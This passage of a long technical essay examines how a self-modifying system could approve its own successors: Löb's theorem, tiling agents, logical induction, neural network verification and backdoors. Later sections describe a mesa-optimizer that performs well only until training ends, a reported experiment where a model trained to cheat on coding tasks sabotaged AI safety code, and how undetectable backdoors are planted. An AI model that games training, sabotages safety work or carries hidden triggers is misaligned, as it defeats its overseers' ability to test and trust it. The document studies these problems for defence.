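The builder must ultimately define the gate's standard by an ordinary property such as "keeps every job". Suppose the builder instead lets the system judge its own handovers, by calling an action acceptable if it is safe or if L proves that it is acceptable. By this definition, L can prove that "if L proves that an action is acceptable, then it is acceptable". By Löb's theorem, L then proves that every action is acceptable, including deleting the whole list of jobs.

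A frozen logic limits what the system can prove. This matters little for most software because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, ZFC is already more than sufficient for ordinary mathematics. The larger problem is that the system can't correct a mistake in the logic or in the frozen rule. If an axiom is false, every later version will keep using it until someone outside the system intervenes.

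Freezing is also harder to apply to an agent with broad goals than to a scheduler. One commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* proposed an AI whose methods of thinking and deciding never change, while its beliefs do. The commenter warned that the restrictions that stop the AI from damaging itself might also stop it from becoming very intelligent, and that a fixed goal may lose its meaning after a change in the beliefs it refers to.

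### Relying on ordinary evidence

The remaining option is to stop requiring proof. People make plans that depend on their future judgement without formally proving that it is sound. Some critics concluded that an AI could do the same, or could observe a proposed successor in simulation. Self-modifying agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine already choose changes based on test results, which Löb's theorem doesn't prevent.

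They give up protection against errors that accumulate over many changes. An error budget can limit these errors only by requiring more and more evidence. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff preferred proofs because, if the axioms are true, a thousand valid proofs are no riskier than one.

Soundness bugs weaken this argument somewhat, because a persistent proposer may find one even if the axioms are true. The risk from false axioms also differs from the risk in testing, because one false axiom can undermine every approval at once.

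Some researchers hope for a method between proof and testing. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses programs that estimate a quantity from the arguments they have been given so far, and revise the estimate when they are given more. Such a program might also revise its estimate given evidence that a good argument exists, before it receives the argument itself. This would be a form of self-trust, and Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule it out, because the program can revise the estimate again later. The paper presents this as plausible but doesn't prove it, and an estimate that may change is a weaker basis than a proof for an irreversible update.

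Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that something like proof might suit particular changes at certain stages of development, especially changes to the code that represents or interprets the system's goals, where one mistake could be catastrophic. They didn't claim that a realistic AI would use proofs for everything.

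## Approving a successor that reasons as powerfully as its maker

The programmers of a strong chess program usually can't predict its next move. If they could, they would play as well as it does. They may still have good reason to expect it to win, because they know it looks for winning moves and is good at finding them. Similarly, a system that builds a more capable successor has to judge it without usually being able to predict what it will do. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein named this problem Vingean reflection in 2015, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

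By Löb's theorem, a maker that insists on proofs can't assume that everything proved by a successor with equally powerful reasoning is true. Giving each successor a weaker logic than its maker's avoids this problem, but eventually there is no weaker logic left to use. Most proposals since 2013 give up something else, such as part of the guarantee or the requirement of certainty.

### Safe until step κ

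In 2013, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Fallenstein worked out a method called parametric polymorphism, in which every version uses the same logic. Start with an ordinary logic L and add a name, κ (kappa), for some whole number, without saying which. Then add an axiom for every statement φ about κ:

if κ > 0 and the extended logic proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

This is a reflection principle with a small loss, because a proof about κ supports only the claim about κ − 1.

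Anyone who accepts L can see that the new axioms are harmless. If κ is 0, they assert nothing, so everything the extended logic proves is true when κ is 0. The axioms are therefore true when κ is 1, since they then assert only φ(0). The same reasoning applies to 2, 3 and every later number.

Suppose agent A acts at step 0 and wants to build agent B, which will act at step 1. Each acts only if the extended logic proves that the κ steps after its action will be safe. A can reason as follows:

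1. B will act only if the logic proves that steps 2 to κ + 1 are safe.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the new axioms allow A to replace κ with κ − 1, so steps 2 to κ really are safe.
3. A can check step 1 directly.
4. Steps 1 to κ are therefore safe, which is all that A's own rule requires. If κ is 0, the rule requires nothing.

A's trust in B falls one step short, but B also starts one step later, so these differences cancel. B can use the same argument to approve its own successor, and this can continue indefinitely.

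The drawback is that each version proves safety only up to step κ, not for all time, and it can't even prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, it could also prove its own consistency (by taking φ to be False), and by Gödel's theorem it would then be inconsistent. The builder knows that the argument works for every κ, and so can conclude that the system stays safe forever. This approach is harder to use for an agent with long-term goals, because the agent would plan as if nothing after step κ mattered.

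The unknown limit does prevent a different failure, which Yudkowsky described as the procrastination paradox. If the scheduler has to make a backup eventually and each version fully trusts the next, every version can conclude that its successor will make the backup, so none ever does. With the limit κ, the task becomes "make the backup within κ steps". The current version can't rule out that κ is 0, so it can't put the job off.

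### A descent that never reaches the bottom

Fallenstein also showed in 2013 that there can be an infinite sequence of logics in which each proves the next one consistent. In one version, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on all contain ordinary arithmetic, and each Tₙ has one extra axiom: "if the number n does not encode a proof of False in set theory, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". For any particular n, Tₙ can check the condition by calculation. If set theory is consistent, the condition always holds, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

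Suppose one of these logics were inconsistent. Arithmetic would then refute its extra axiom, and so prove that n passes the test and that the next logic is also inconsistent. The same would hold for every later logic, so every later number would pass the test. Set theory could formalize this argument and thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

Consistency is enough for approving a successor when the property is like "never deletes a user's file". If a program did delete a file, a logic that contains arithmetic could prove it by tracing the run, so that logic, if consistent, couldn't also prove that the program never does.

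Each handover still weakens the logic, although it can always be weakened again. A scheduler's permission to build a successor also depends, strangely, on a search for contradictions in set theory. A builder might reasonably worry about a design whose safety depends on such a coincidence.

### Borrowing from a stronger logic

In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light, the proof assistant he wrote, to examine its own logic. Because of Gödel's theorem, he had to change the logic slightly for each proof. He used ordinary HOL to prove the consistency of a version that lacks the axiom of infinity, which states that an infinite set exists. He also proved the consistency of full HOL, using a version with an added axiom that a very large set exists.

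Neither theorem proves in HOL that HOL is consistent, but both are useful for finding bugs. For example, a mistake in the rule for replacing a variable would make the logic inconsistent with or without infinite sets, so the proof would have failed. Harrison's model of the checker left out the rules for introducing definitions, but later work leading to Candle covered them.

To act on a successor's conclusions, a gate needs more than the successor's consistency. In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a tool in HOL4 that produces theorems of the form "if HOL proves φ, then φ". Inside HOL4, the tool constructs a model in which everything HOL proves is true, and then shows that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. If φ is about the scheduler's job list, for example, the sets that represent lists in the model must correspond to HOL4's own lists.

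HOL can't prove that such a model exists, so Fallenstein and Kumar assumed a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms can't establish its existence. The successor's logic is still weaker than the maker's because it lacks this assumption. To let the process repeat, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. Their method, model polymorphism, resembles the κ construction, but its proofs leave the model unspecified instead of the number κ. A maker can apply its successor's proofs to the models inside its own model.

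Many set theorists are comfortable with large cardinals, but a builder has to accept a much stronger assumption than verifying a sorting routine would require. Fallenstein and Kumar's work is also the closest this family of ideas has come to software. It is a library for a theorem prover, though, and the self-replacing system is its intended application.

### Logics too weak for Gödel's theorem

The logician Dan Willard found consistent logical systems that prove their own consistency using an axiom that the whole system, including that axiom, is consistent. Such an axiom is easy to write, but adding it to ordinary arithmetic makes the resulting system inconsistent.

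One of his main systems can prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two have a product. This matters because multiplication makes numbers grow much faster than addition does. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, while ten squarings give a number with 309 digits. Gödel's argument needs very large numbers to encode statements about proofs, and the system can't prove that all these numbers exist without proving that products always exist.

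Even then, the system proves only that no contradiction can be derived in a restricted style of proof, which doesn't allow a lemma to be proved once and reused. Proofs in that style can be astronomically longer than ordinary ones. To rule out contradictions in ordinary proofs, the system has to give up even the claim that every number has a next one. A gate that used such a logic could not easily prove that a program which multiplies two numbers always returns an answer. Willard's systems are valuable for showing exactly where Gödel's theorem stops applying, but they are a poor basis for verifying software.

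### One proof at a time

Sergei Artemov has argued since 2019 that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem is too pessimistic. Consistency means that no proof ends in False, and Artemov treats this as a separate claim about each proof instead of one statement about all of them. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard system for whole numbers, can prove each of these claims. The formulas in any given proof D have limited complexity, and PA can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity. PA can therefore show that every line of D is true, so D doesn't end in False. Artemov's procedure produces such an argument for every D, and PA can verify that the procedure works.

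One objection is that the conclusion "for every D, PA proves that D does not end in False" is too easy to reach. If D doesn't end in False, PA can prove this by a direct check of D. If D does end in False, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including the claim about D. This argument works for any comparable system, consistent or not, so it gives no evidence of consistency. Artemov's route through truth definitions has more content, and it may well be what the mathematician David Hilbert wanted when he asked for consistency proofs. But to accept all of a successor's proofs in advance, a gate still needs the reflection principle to get from "each instance has a proof" to "all instances are true".

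A gate may not need to take that last step. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a puzzle in which a program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts program Y as its successor. X should say yes to chocolate, and so should every program in every chain of successors. If X accepts Y only when it can prove that Y and every program in Y's chains of successors will say yes to chocolate, Löb's theorem prevents X from accepting a copy of itself.

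A reader solved this by having X accept Y if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts no successor that X would refuse. X can now accept a copy of itself, since a copy refuses exactly what X refuses. The Milawa theorem prover used much the same condition when one checker approved the next.

*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) starts instead from a definition of a good program. A program is good if it says yes to chocolate and accepts a successor only when there is a proof that the successor is good. The program X accepts whatever it can prove good. To accept itself, X has to show that everything it accepts has a proof of being good, which is true by definition. Written out in full, this is the same rule as the reader's, because X accepts something exactly when it has a proof of being good.

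The equivalence means that no later program can accept anything X would have rejected, so a successor can be faster than X but not more permissive. The 2025 post gives an example of a program that X wrongly rejects, one that accepts a successor if there is a proof that there is a proof that the successor is good. This program is safe if PA is sound, but to approve it X would need to prove that whenever PA proves a proof exists, one does.

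This approach also freezes the logic, but it has the advantage that the system can approve its own handovers under the frozen rule. The belief that the logic is sound still has to come from the builder.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

One commenter on the 2025 post suggested accepting a successor that is very likely to be safe, with an allowed chance of failure that shrinks at each handover, like shares of an error budget. The post's author replied that this would still require a reason to trust that the probabilities are sensible on the questions that matter for safety.

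There was already some hope that probabilities would behave better than proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation, made in 2013, that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. They wanted it to satisfy the following rule for every statement φ and all fractions a and b:

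if the probability of φ is strictly between a and b, then the system is certain that it is strictly between a and b.

This rule can assign a consistent probability even to a statement about its own probability. Let G be the statement "the probability of G is less than 50%". If the probability of G were 40%, the system would be certain that it was below 50%, and therefore certain of G, so the probability would have to be 100%. If it were 60%, the system would be certain that G was false, so the probability would have to be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except exactly 50%, which the rule allows because it never requires the system to be certain about an exact value. The system can know the probability of G to within a billionth, but it can't know whether that probability is just below 50%.

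Christiano and colleagues proved that a coherent assignment of probabilities satisfying the rule exists. No program can calculate such an assignment, because it has to give probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every disprovable statement. An update gate has to run as a program, so it cannot use one.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for estimating the probability of mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents on day n means a probability of 70% on that day. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and the algorithm sets new prices each day.

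A sequence of prices is good if no trader can exploit it, and such a sequence is called a logical inductor. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell, using computing time that grows no faster than some power of n. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible winnings grow without limit. Many useful properties follow from ruling this out. For example, if a program outputs only even numbers, prices will come to reflect that pattern, because otherwise a trader that detected it first could keep making money.

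A logical inductor based on PA can't become certain that PA is consistent. Its long-run price for that statement stays strictly between $0 and $1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's price on day n for "PA has no proof of False with at most f(n) symbols" approaches $1. This also holds for proofs in any other consistent system whose axioms a program can list, including systems stronger than PA, such as standard set theory. For an endless sequence of inconsistent systems that are easy to describe, the inductor's prices for their consistency approach $0, even when the contradictions take a very long time to find.

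A system that accepts high probability where it can't get proof could move to a better logic. A scheduler that reasons in PA can't prove that set theory is safe to adopt, but it could come to assign high probability to the claim that set theory will produce no contradiction in any proof short enough for the scheduler to encounter.

### Trusting tomorrow's prices

Self-trust requires an inductor to defer to its future prices, and it isn't enough for today's price to equal the price the inductor expects later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a later presentation of the theory, points out that a reasoner could assign a claim 50%, satisfy this equality, and still distrust its future beliefs. It might expect to become certain later that the claim is true or that it is false, with equal chances of each, and expect to be wrong in both cases. Its expected future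 probability would still be 50%.

The self-trust theorem rules this out in the long run. Let φₙ be the statement under consideration on day n, let p be a probability such as 90%, and let f(n) be some later day. Define a number I that depends on the price of φₙ on the later day. I is 0 if that price is p or less, rises steadily as the price goes above p, and reaches 1 when the price is at least p + δ, for some small margin δ. Write E for the value the inductor expects on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if true and 0 if false. Then

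E(φₙ × I) ≥ p × E(I),

apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n increases. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give φₙ a probability above 90%, it already gives φₙ a probability of at least about 90% on that supposition. It doesn't need to know what argument will persuade it.

If the left side were regularly too small, a trader could buy the contract on the left, sell the one on the right, and keep the difference. On the later day, I is a known number. If it is above 0, shares in φₙ cost more than p, so the trader can sell I of them and cover what it owes. The trader would profit every time, which the definition of a logical inductor forbids.

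The value of I rises gradually because of paradoxes. Suppose φₙ is "the price of this statement on day f(n) will be at most p". If the inductor learned that the price would be above p, it should treat φₙ as false, not as probably true. With a gradual threshold, the later price can settle so close to p that I is almost 0, and the inequality then imposes almost no constraint.

### Why a limit is no help tomorrow

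"The error shrinks to zero" means that for any tolerance, such as one percentage point, the error eventually stays within it. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. The scheduler has to decide about a successor on a particular day, say day 400, and the theorem is compatible with an error of any size on that day.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor remains one after any change to finitely many days' prices. Replacing the first million days' prices with nonsense would leave every guarantee intact. A builder can only check the inductor's record over a finite number of days, so the builder can never use the definition alone to establish that the early period is over.

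No program can work out, for every statement, a day after which its price will stay within 10 cents of its final value. If one could, reading the price on that day would separate theorems, which end at $1, from refuted statements, which end at $0. Logicians have proved that no program that always finishes can do this for all the theorems and refuted statements of arithmetic. Prices for particular kinds of statement may settle at a known rate, but someone would have to prove that for the kind a gate depends on. Garrabrant and colleagues also call the algorithm "ultimately impractical", partly because it wastes computing resources.

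### Agents with no wish to change themselves

Demski and colleagues analyze trust in successors in terms of decisions instead of proofs. One version of an agent trusts a later version if, given the chance, the earlier version would not prefer to modify the later one. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier versions trust later ones to keep those properties.

Ordinary ways of making decisions often fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse. An agent that foresees this would want to rewrite itself before the toss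 so that it pays.

Updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai in 2009, avoids the conflict. An agent following it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. Such an agent has less reason to restrict its later choices.

If the agent chooses its whole policy at once, a tiling theorem is easy to prove. Demski and colleagues assume that outcomes depend only on what the agent does, not on how it comes to do it. A policy in which the agent rewrites itself is then worth the same as one that produces identical behavior without the rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But this setup does not model Vingean reflection, because the agent settles everything in a single calculation at the start and no later version does any new thinking.

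Their more ambitious theorem concerns an agent that chooses each action when it is needed. The agent knows that it will later choose whatever it then judges best, but not what that will be. The theorem needs several assumptions, including that each self-modification changes only one future response. The most demanding assumption is that the agent values its later choice at least as highly as the option that looks best now. Suppose option X looks worth 60 today and option Y looks worth 50. The agent must value "whatever I choose later" at 60 or more. If it valued that choice at 55, because its later self might make a mistake, it would do better to rewrite itself now to force option X.

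Demski and colleagues admit that this is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They say it almost violates the requirement that the maker can't predict the successor. They also describe their results as mathematical sketches. Even with complete proofs, the theorems would show only that the agent has no reason to change, which is reassuring only if the agent was already safe.

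A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the demanding assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, its preference for rewriting itself is also at most ε, because the error doesn't grow in the rest of the proof. The paper then gives conditions under which a learning agent's error averages to zero over time. One condition is that the agent's choice in one situation is not evidence about its choice in another. The paper offers ways to drop this condition, one of which requires the agent to explore.

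A guarantee that an agent's average error tends to zero is even weaker than a guarantee that its error at each step does. An agent could make a full-sized mistake at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and none in between. After about a million steps it would have made 21 mistakes, an average of 0.00002 per step, and it would never stop making them. This might be acceptable for a trading program, but if a system can permanently change itself, any one of those mistakes could be the last decision it makes in its original form. Exploration has the same problem. Demski and colleagues note that an agent can't learn whether a permanent change was good, because it never finishes seeing the consequences.

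A logical inductor can't simply supply the missing probabilities either, because an updateless agent acts on what it would have wanted at the beginning, and an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski's essay *Coherent Care* counts the need to supply a starting point as a real drawback of the theory, and asks which mathematical truths that starting point should already contain. Another idea, from Scott Garrabrant, is to let different instances of the agent communicate. In notes posted in October 2025, Demski recalls that the first proof sketch along these lines turned out to be wrong (abramdemski, 2025). *Coherent Care* describes the next theorem as still being planned.

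### What each construction keeps

| Construction | Strength of the successor's logic | Can the logic change? | Guarantee for the next decision | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown limit κ | Same | No | Yes, up to step κ | Theory |
| Endless descent | Weaker each time | Only downwards | Yes | Theory |
| Model polymorphism | Same | No | Yes, given the large cardinals | A library for HOL4 |
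| Harrison's proofs | One axiom weaker than the logic that approves it | Only downwards | Yes | Machine-checked proofs |
| Willard's systems | Same, but very weak | No | Only consistency, for restricted proofs | Theory |
| Artemov's method | Same | No | For each proof in hand | Theory |
| Accept only what X accepts | Same or weaker | Only downwards | Yes, if the logic is sound | Milawa uses a similar rule |
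| Christiano and colleagues | Doesn't apply | No | None, since no program can compute it | An existence proof |
| Logical induction | May be stronger | Yes | No | An impractical algorithm |
| Demski and colleagues | Doesn't apply | The decision rule stays the same | Yes, under very strong assumptions | Proof sketches |

Every construction in the table that gives a proof-based guarantee for the next decision either keeps the same logic or moves to a weaker one. Logical induction is the only construction there that provides a reason to adopt a stronger logic, but it doesn't establish when that reason becomes good enough to act on.

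Working systems rely on tests instead. Zhang and colleagues describe one, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the programs that judge the agents evolve along with the agents. For a gate like the scheduler's, the most useful of these ideas is probably the rule of accepting only what the current version would accept, because it is simple and something like it has worked in practice in Milawa. If the scheduler needs a stronger logic, a person will have to choose it.

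## Checking components that were trained, not written

A sound logic and a flawless proof checker do not help much with the scheduler's third proposed change, the neural network that would replace the earliest-deadline rule. The program that runs a network is short. It multiplies the inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this for each layer. An engineer can prove that this program always stops and does its arithmetic correctly. But the same program runs both good and bad networks, which differ in their weights. There may be millions of weights, and nobody chose any of them for a stated purpose.

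A proof also needs a precise statement to prove, and "runs the jobs people really need first" is too vague. Some weaker statements are precise enough. The network in the first section broke the sorting routine because it could rank three jobs in a circle. A designer can rule this out without looking at the weights by having the network score each job separately, then putting higher scores first and breaking ties by job number. The order is then always consistent, so the old proof about the sorting routine applies again, even if the scores are terrible.

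### Selected for a good score

Training searches for weights that score well on a set of examples. Suppose the payroll department's jobs were nearly always urgent last year. A network that always puts payroll first will do well in training and on any test drawn from the same year. It will fail when payroll starts submitting routine reports.

That network has learned a bad rule. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a more worrying possibility, in which the network itself searches for actions that score highly on some objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the training algorithm that produced it the base optimizer. An image classifier normally isn't a mesa-optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything, even if its error rate is low. A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training,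 because training selects only for behaviour on the training examples.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats this as part of a wider problem called subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working at cross purposes. For example, a system that builds houses might create a part whose only goal is to build stairs. It is also hard to get a part to do a task without rewarding it for convincing the rest of the system that the task is done. People can manage both difficulties in parts they design, but they have much less control over parts found by a large search, as trained components are.

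In the worst case, a mesa-optimizer could detect that it is in training and perform well only until training ends. Demski and Garrabrant use an example to show why testing can't rule this out. Suppose a program should only ever output 1, and the tester can't read its code. Some programs output 1 for a very long time and then output 0. To be certain about a program of length L, the tester must watch for longer than the maximum delay before a 0 among all such programs of that length. That maximum delay grows faster than any computable function of L, so the tester has no general way to compute when it is safe to stop.

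The argument concerns certainty about arbitrary programs with unlimited memory, and a builder may accept a weaker guarantee, such as a statistical bound from testing. But these bounds assume that the test cases resemble real use. A component that behaves differently when it detects a test breaks that assumption, no matter how many tests it passes.

In 2019, this was mostly theory. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations,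 but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent.

The experiment shows that selecting for a score can produce harmful behaviour that the score never measured. It doesn't show that the model was a mesa-optimizer, because nobody identified an objective inside it. That same month, Evan Hubinger (evhub 2025) wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

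### A two-neuron network, by cases

Some questions about a network's weights have exact answers. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. Suppose a tiny network calculates a job's urgency from x, the number of hours since its deadline, which is negative if the job isn't due yet:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 1)
- score = h₁ − h₂

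We want to prove that the score is between 0 and 1 for every x from −2 to 3. There are infinitely many such numbers, but each of the two neurons is either off, with output 0, or on. That leaves four cases:

| h₁ | h₂ | Values of x | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −2 to 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x, which is between 0 and 1 |
| On | On | 1 to 3 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| Off | On | None, since x would have to be below 0 and above 1 | None |

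The property therefore holds. A quicker method would use the range of each neuron separately. Since h₁ is between 0 and 3, and h₂ is between 0 and 2, this method shows only that the score is between −2 and 3. It does not account for both neurons receiving the same x, much as the eBPF verifier did not account for both parts of its calculation using the same n.

The best verification tools combine the two methods. They calculate rough bounds first, and if these are too loose, they split one neuron into its "on" and "off" cases and try again. Here, splitting h₂ is enough. When h₂ is off, x is at most 1, so the score equals h₁ and is between 0 and 1. When h₂ is on, h₁ must be on too, and the score is exactly 1.

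Each neuron in a ReLU network is either on or off, so a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. ACAS Xu, a set of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, has 300 neurons in each network, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input within given limits that leads to a forbidden output. The difficulty is in finding the right combination, because once it is known which neurons are on, the network reduces to a set of linear equations and inequalities that a computer can solve quickly.

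Verifying ReLU networks is as hard as any problem in NP, which can be proved by translating logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this condition holds exactly when min(1, a + b + 1 − c) equals 1, and a ReLU neuron can calculate that. The translation also has to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Two more neurons per input can calculate its distance from ½, and requiring that distance to be exactly ½ leaves only 0 and 1. An algorithm that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, and so every problem in NP.

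### What verifiers could prove in 2026

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

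Many of the problems asked whether small changes to an image could change the label that a network gives it. These are the winner's results on four sets of such problems:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
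| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

The difficulty depends on more than size. Some of the VGG16 problems allowed changes to only one pixel, which makes a proof much easier. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The two transformers in the competition had only two or three layers each and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Language models can have billions of parameters, thousands of times as many as the largest transformer in the table.

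These problems start from an image that someone has already labelled, so nobody has to define a cat or a stop sign. A proof then covers every image close to that one, but no others. The scheduler's gate could prove similar facts, for example that moving a deadline by one second never changes a score by much.

A system could also try to prove that a score never falls as the deadline approaches. Properties like this, where one quantity must rise or fall with another, are easy to state, but training doesn't necessarily produce them. In a set of 50 such problems about the ACAS Xu networks, the best tools found a counterexample in every one.

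The tools can be wrong too. In the main track, eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers. The winner gave one, on a set of problems designed to expose faulty verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

A claim that a network is safe counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while the winner could prove only 123. ACT may have a better method, but these problems are poorly suited to exposing errors because their designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like tools to supply proofs that others can check. An update gate should require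 such proofs too, since otherwise the whole verification tool becomes part of its trusted base.

Rounding leaves a smaller gap. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step. As a result, a network can behave differently from its mathematical description when an output is very close to a limit.

### Explanations as certificates

Understanding what calculation a network's weights perform, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, can shorten a proof about the network's performance. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using very small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list.

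There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Trying them all gives the network's exact accuracy, but this soon becomes impossible as the lists get longer. Suppose we know that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. In a proof, we can then group the lists by their largest, second-largest and last numbers, and work out the worst case in each group. There are at most 64³ groups, or about 262,000.

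*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is weak but still true. The explanation therefore works like a certificate in proof-carrying code, and the gate can use one from an untrusted author.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better leads to shorter proofs. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. This unexplained part looks like noise and may largely cancel out, but a proof has to cover the worst case. If there are 100 unexplained terms, each between −0.1 and 0.1, they could add up to 10, although with random signs the total would usually be no more than about 1. Later steps of the calculation can magnify the worst-case total until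 the guarantee is useless. Estimating the typical case instead would help, but the result would no longer be a proof.

In a 2024 follow-up, Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 ways to arrange five objects, so such a network has only 14,400 possible inputs. For 45% of the networks they trained, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. This is progress in explaining networks, but a gate could test all 14,400 inputs instead. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model.

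### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A gate may also receive a network in which someone has planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to find in a reasonable amount of time.

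The most general result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers any classifier, provided the inspector can run the network but can't look inside it. The method relies on digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The altered network behaves like the original unless the input carries a valid signature. Without the key, finding even one input on which the two networks differ would be as hard as forging a signature.

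Another result shows that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an inspector who has the weights, the design of the network and all the training data. It applies to a narrower class of models, which start from randomly chosen features and learn only how to combine them. The attacker uses the agreed training algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered numbers from genuine ones. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks trained in the usual way, so it doesn't show that a backdoor in a language model must be undetectable to someone who can read the weights.

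For the models it does cover, the theorem strictly limits update gates. An efficient gate that never accepts a network with such a backdoor must also reject almost every honest network. If it accepted a fair share of the honest ones, its decisions would distinguish the two kinds, which no efficient test can do.

The gate can avoid this limit by controlling part of the training. The attack depends on the proposer choosing the random numbers, so the gate could choose them itself and repeat the training. This would be practical for a small network like the scheduler's, but hardly for a model that took months to train in a data centre. It also wouldn't protect against a proposer who had tampered with the training data.

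### Defences that do not need to find the backdoor

Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked in 2024 when a defender could detect a trigger as it is used. In their model, an attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on a trigger but behaves as before on nearly all other inputs. The defender receives the function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly selected trigger, so the attacker can't choose a convenient one.

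If the defender has unlimited computing power, defence is possible when the fraction of altered inputs is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the measure of flexibility described in the section on testing.

When computing power is limited, a defence still exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a fresh copy on them and compares the two on the input in question. If the backdoor affects one input in a million and the copy needs 1,000 examples, the chance that any of them triggers the backdoor is about 0.1%. The copy therefore usually gives the normal answer to a trigger input, and its disagreement with the suspect function reveals the trigger.

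Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size, if a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it computes. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence works for all of them either. Networks produced by ordinary training may be easier to defend, but nobody has proved this.

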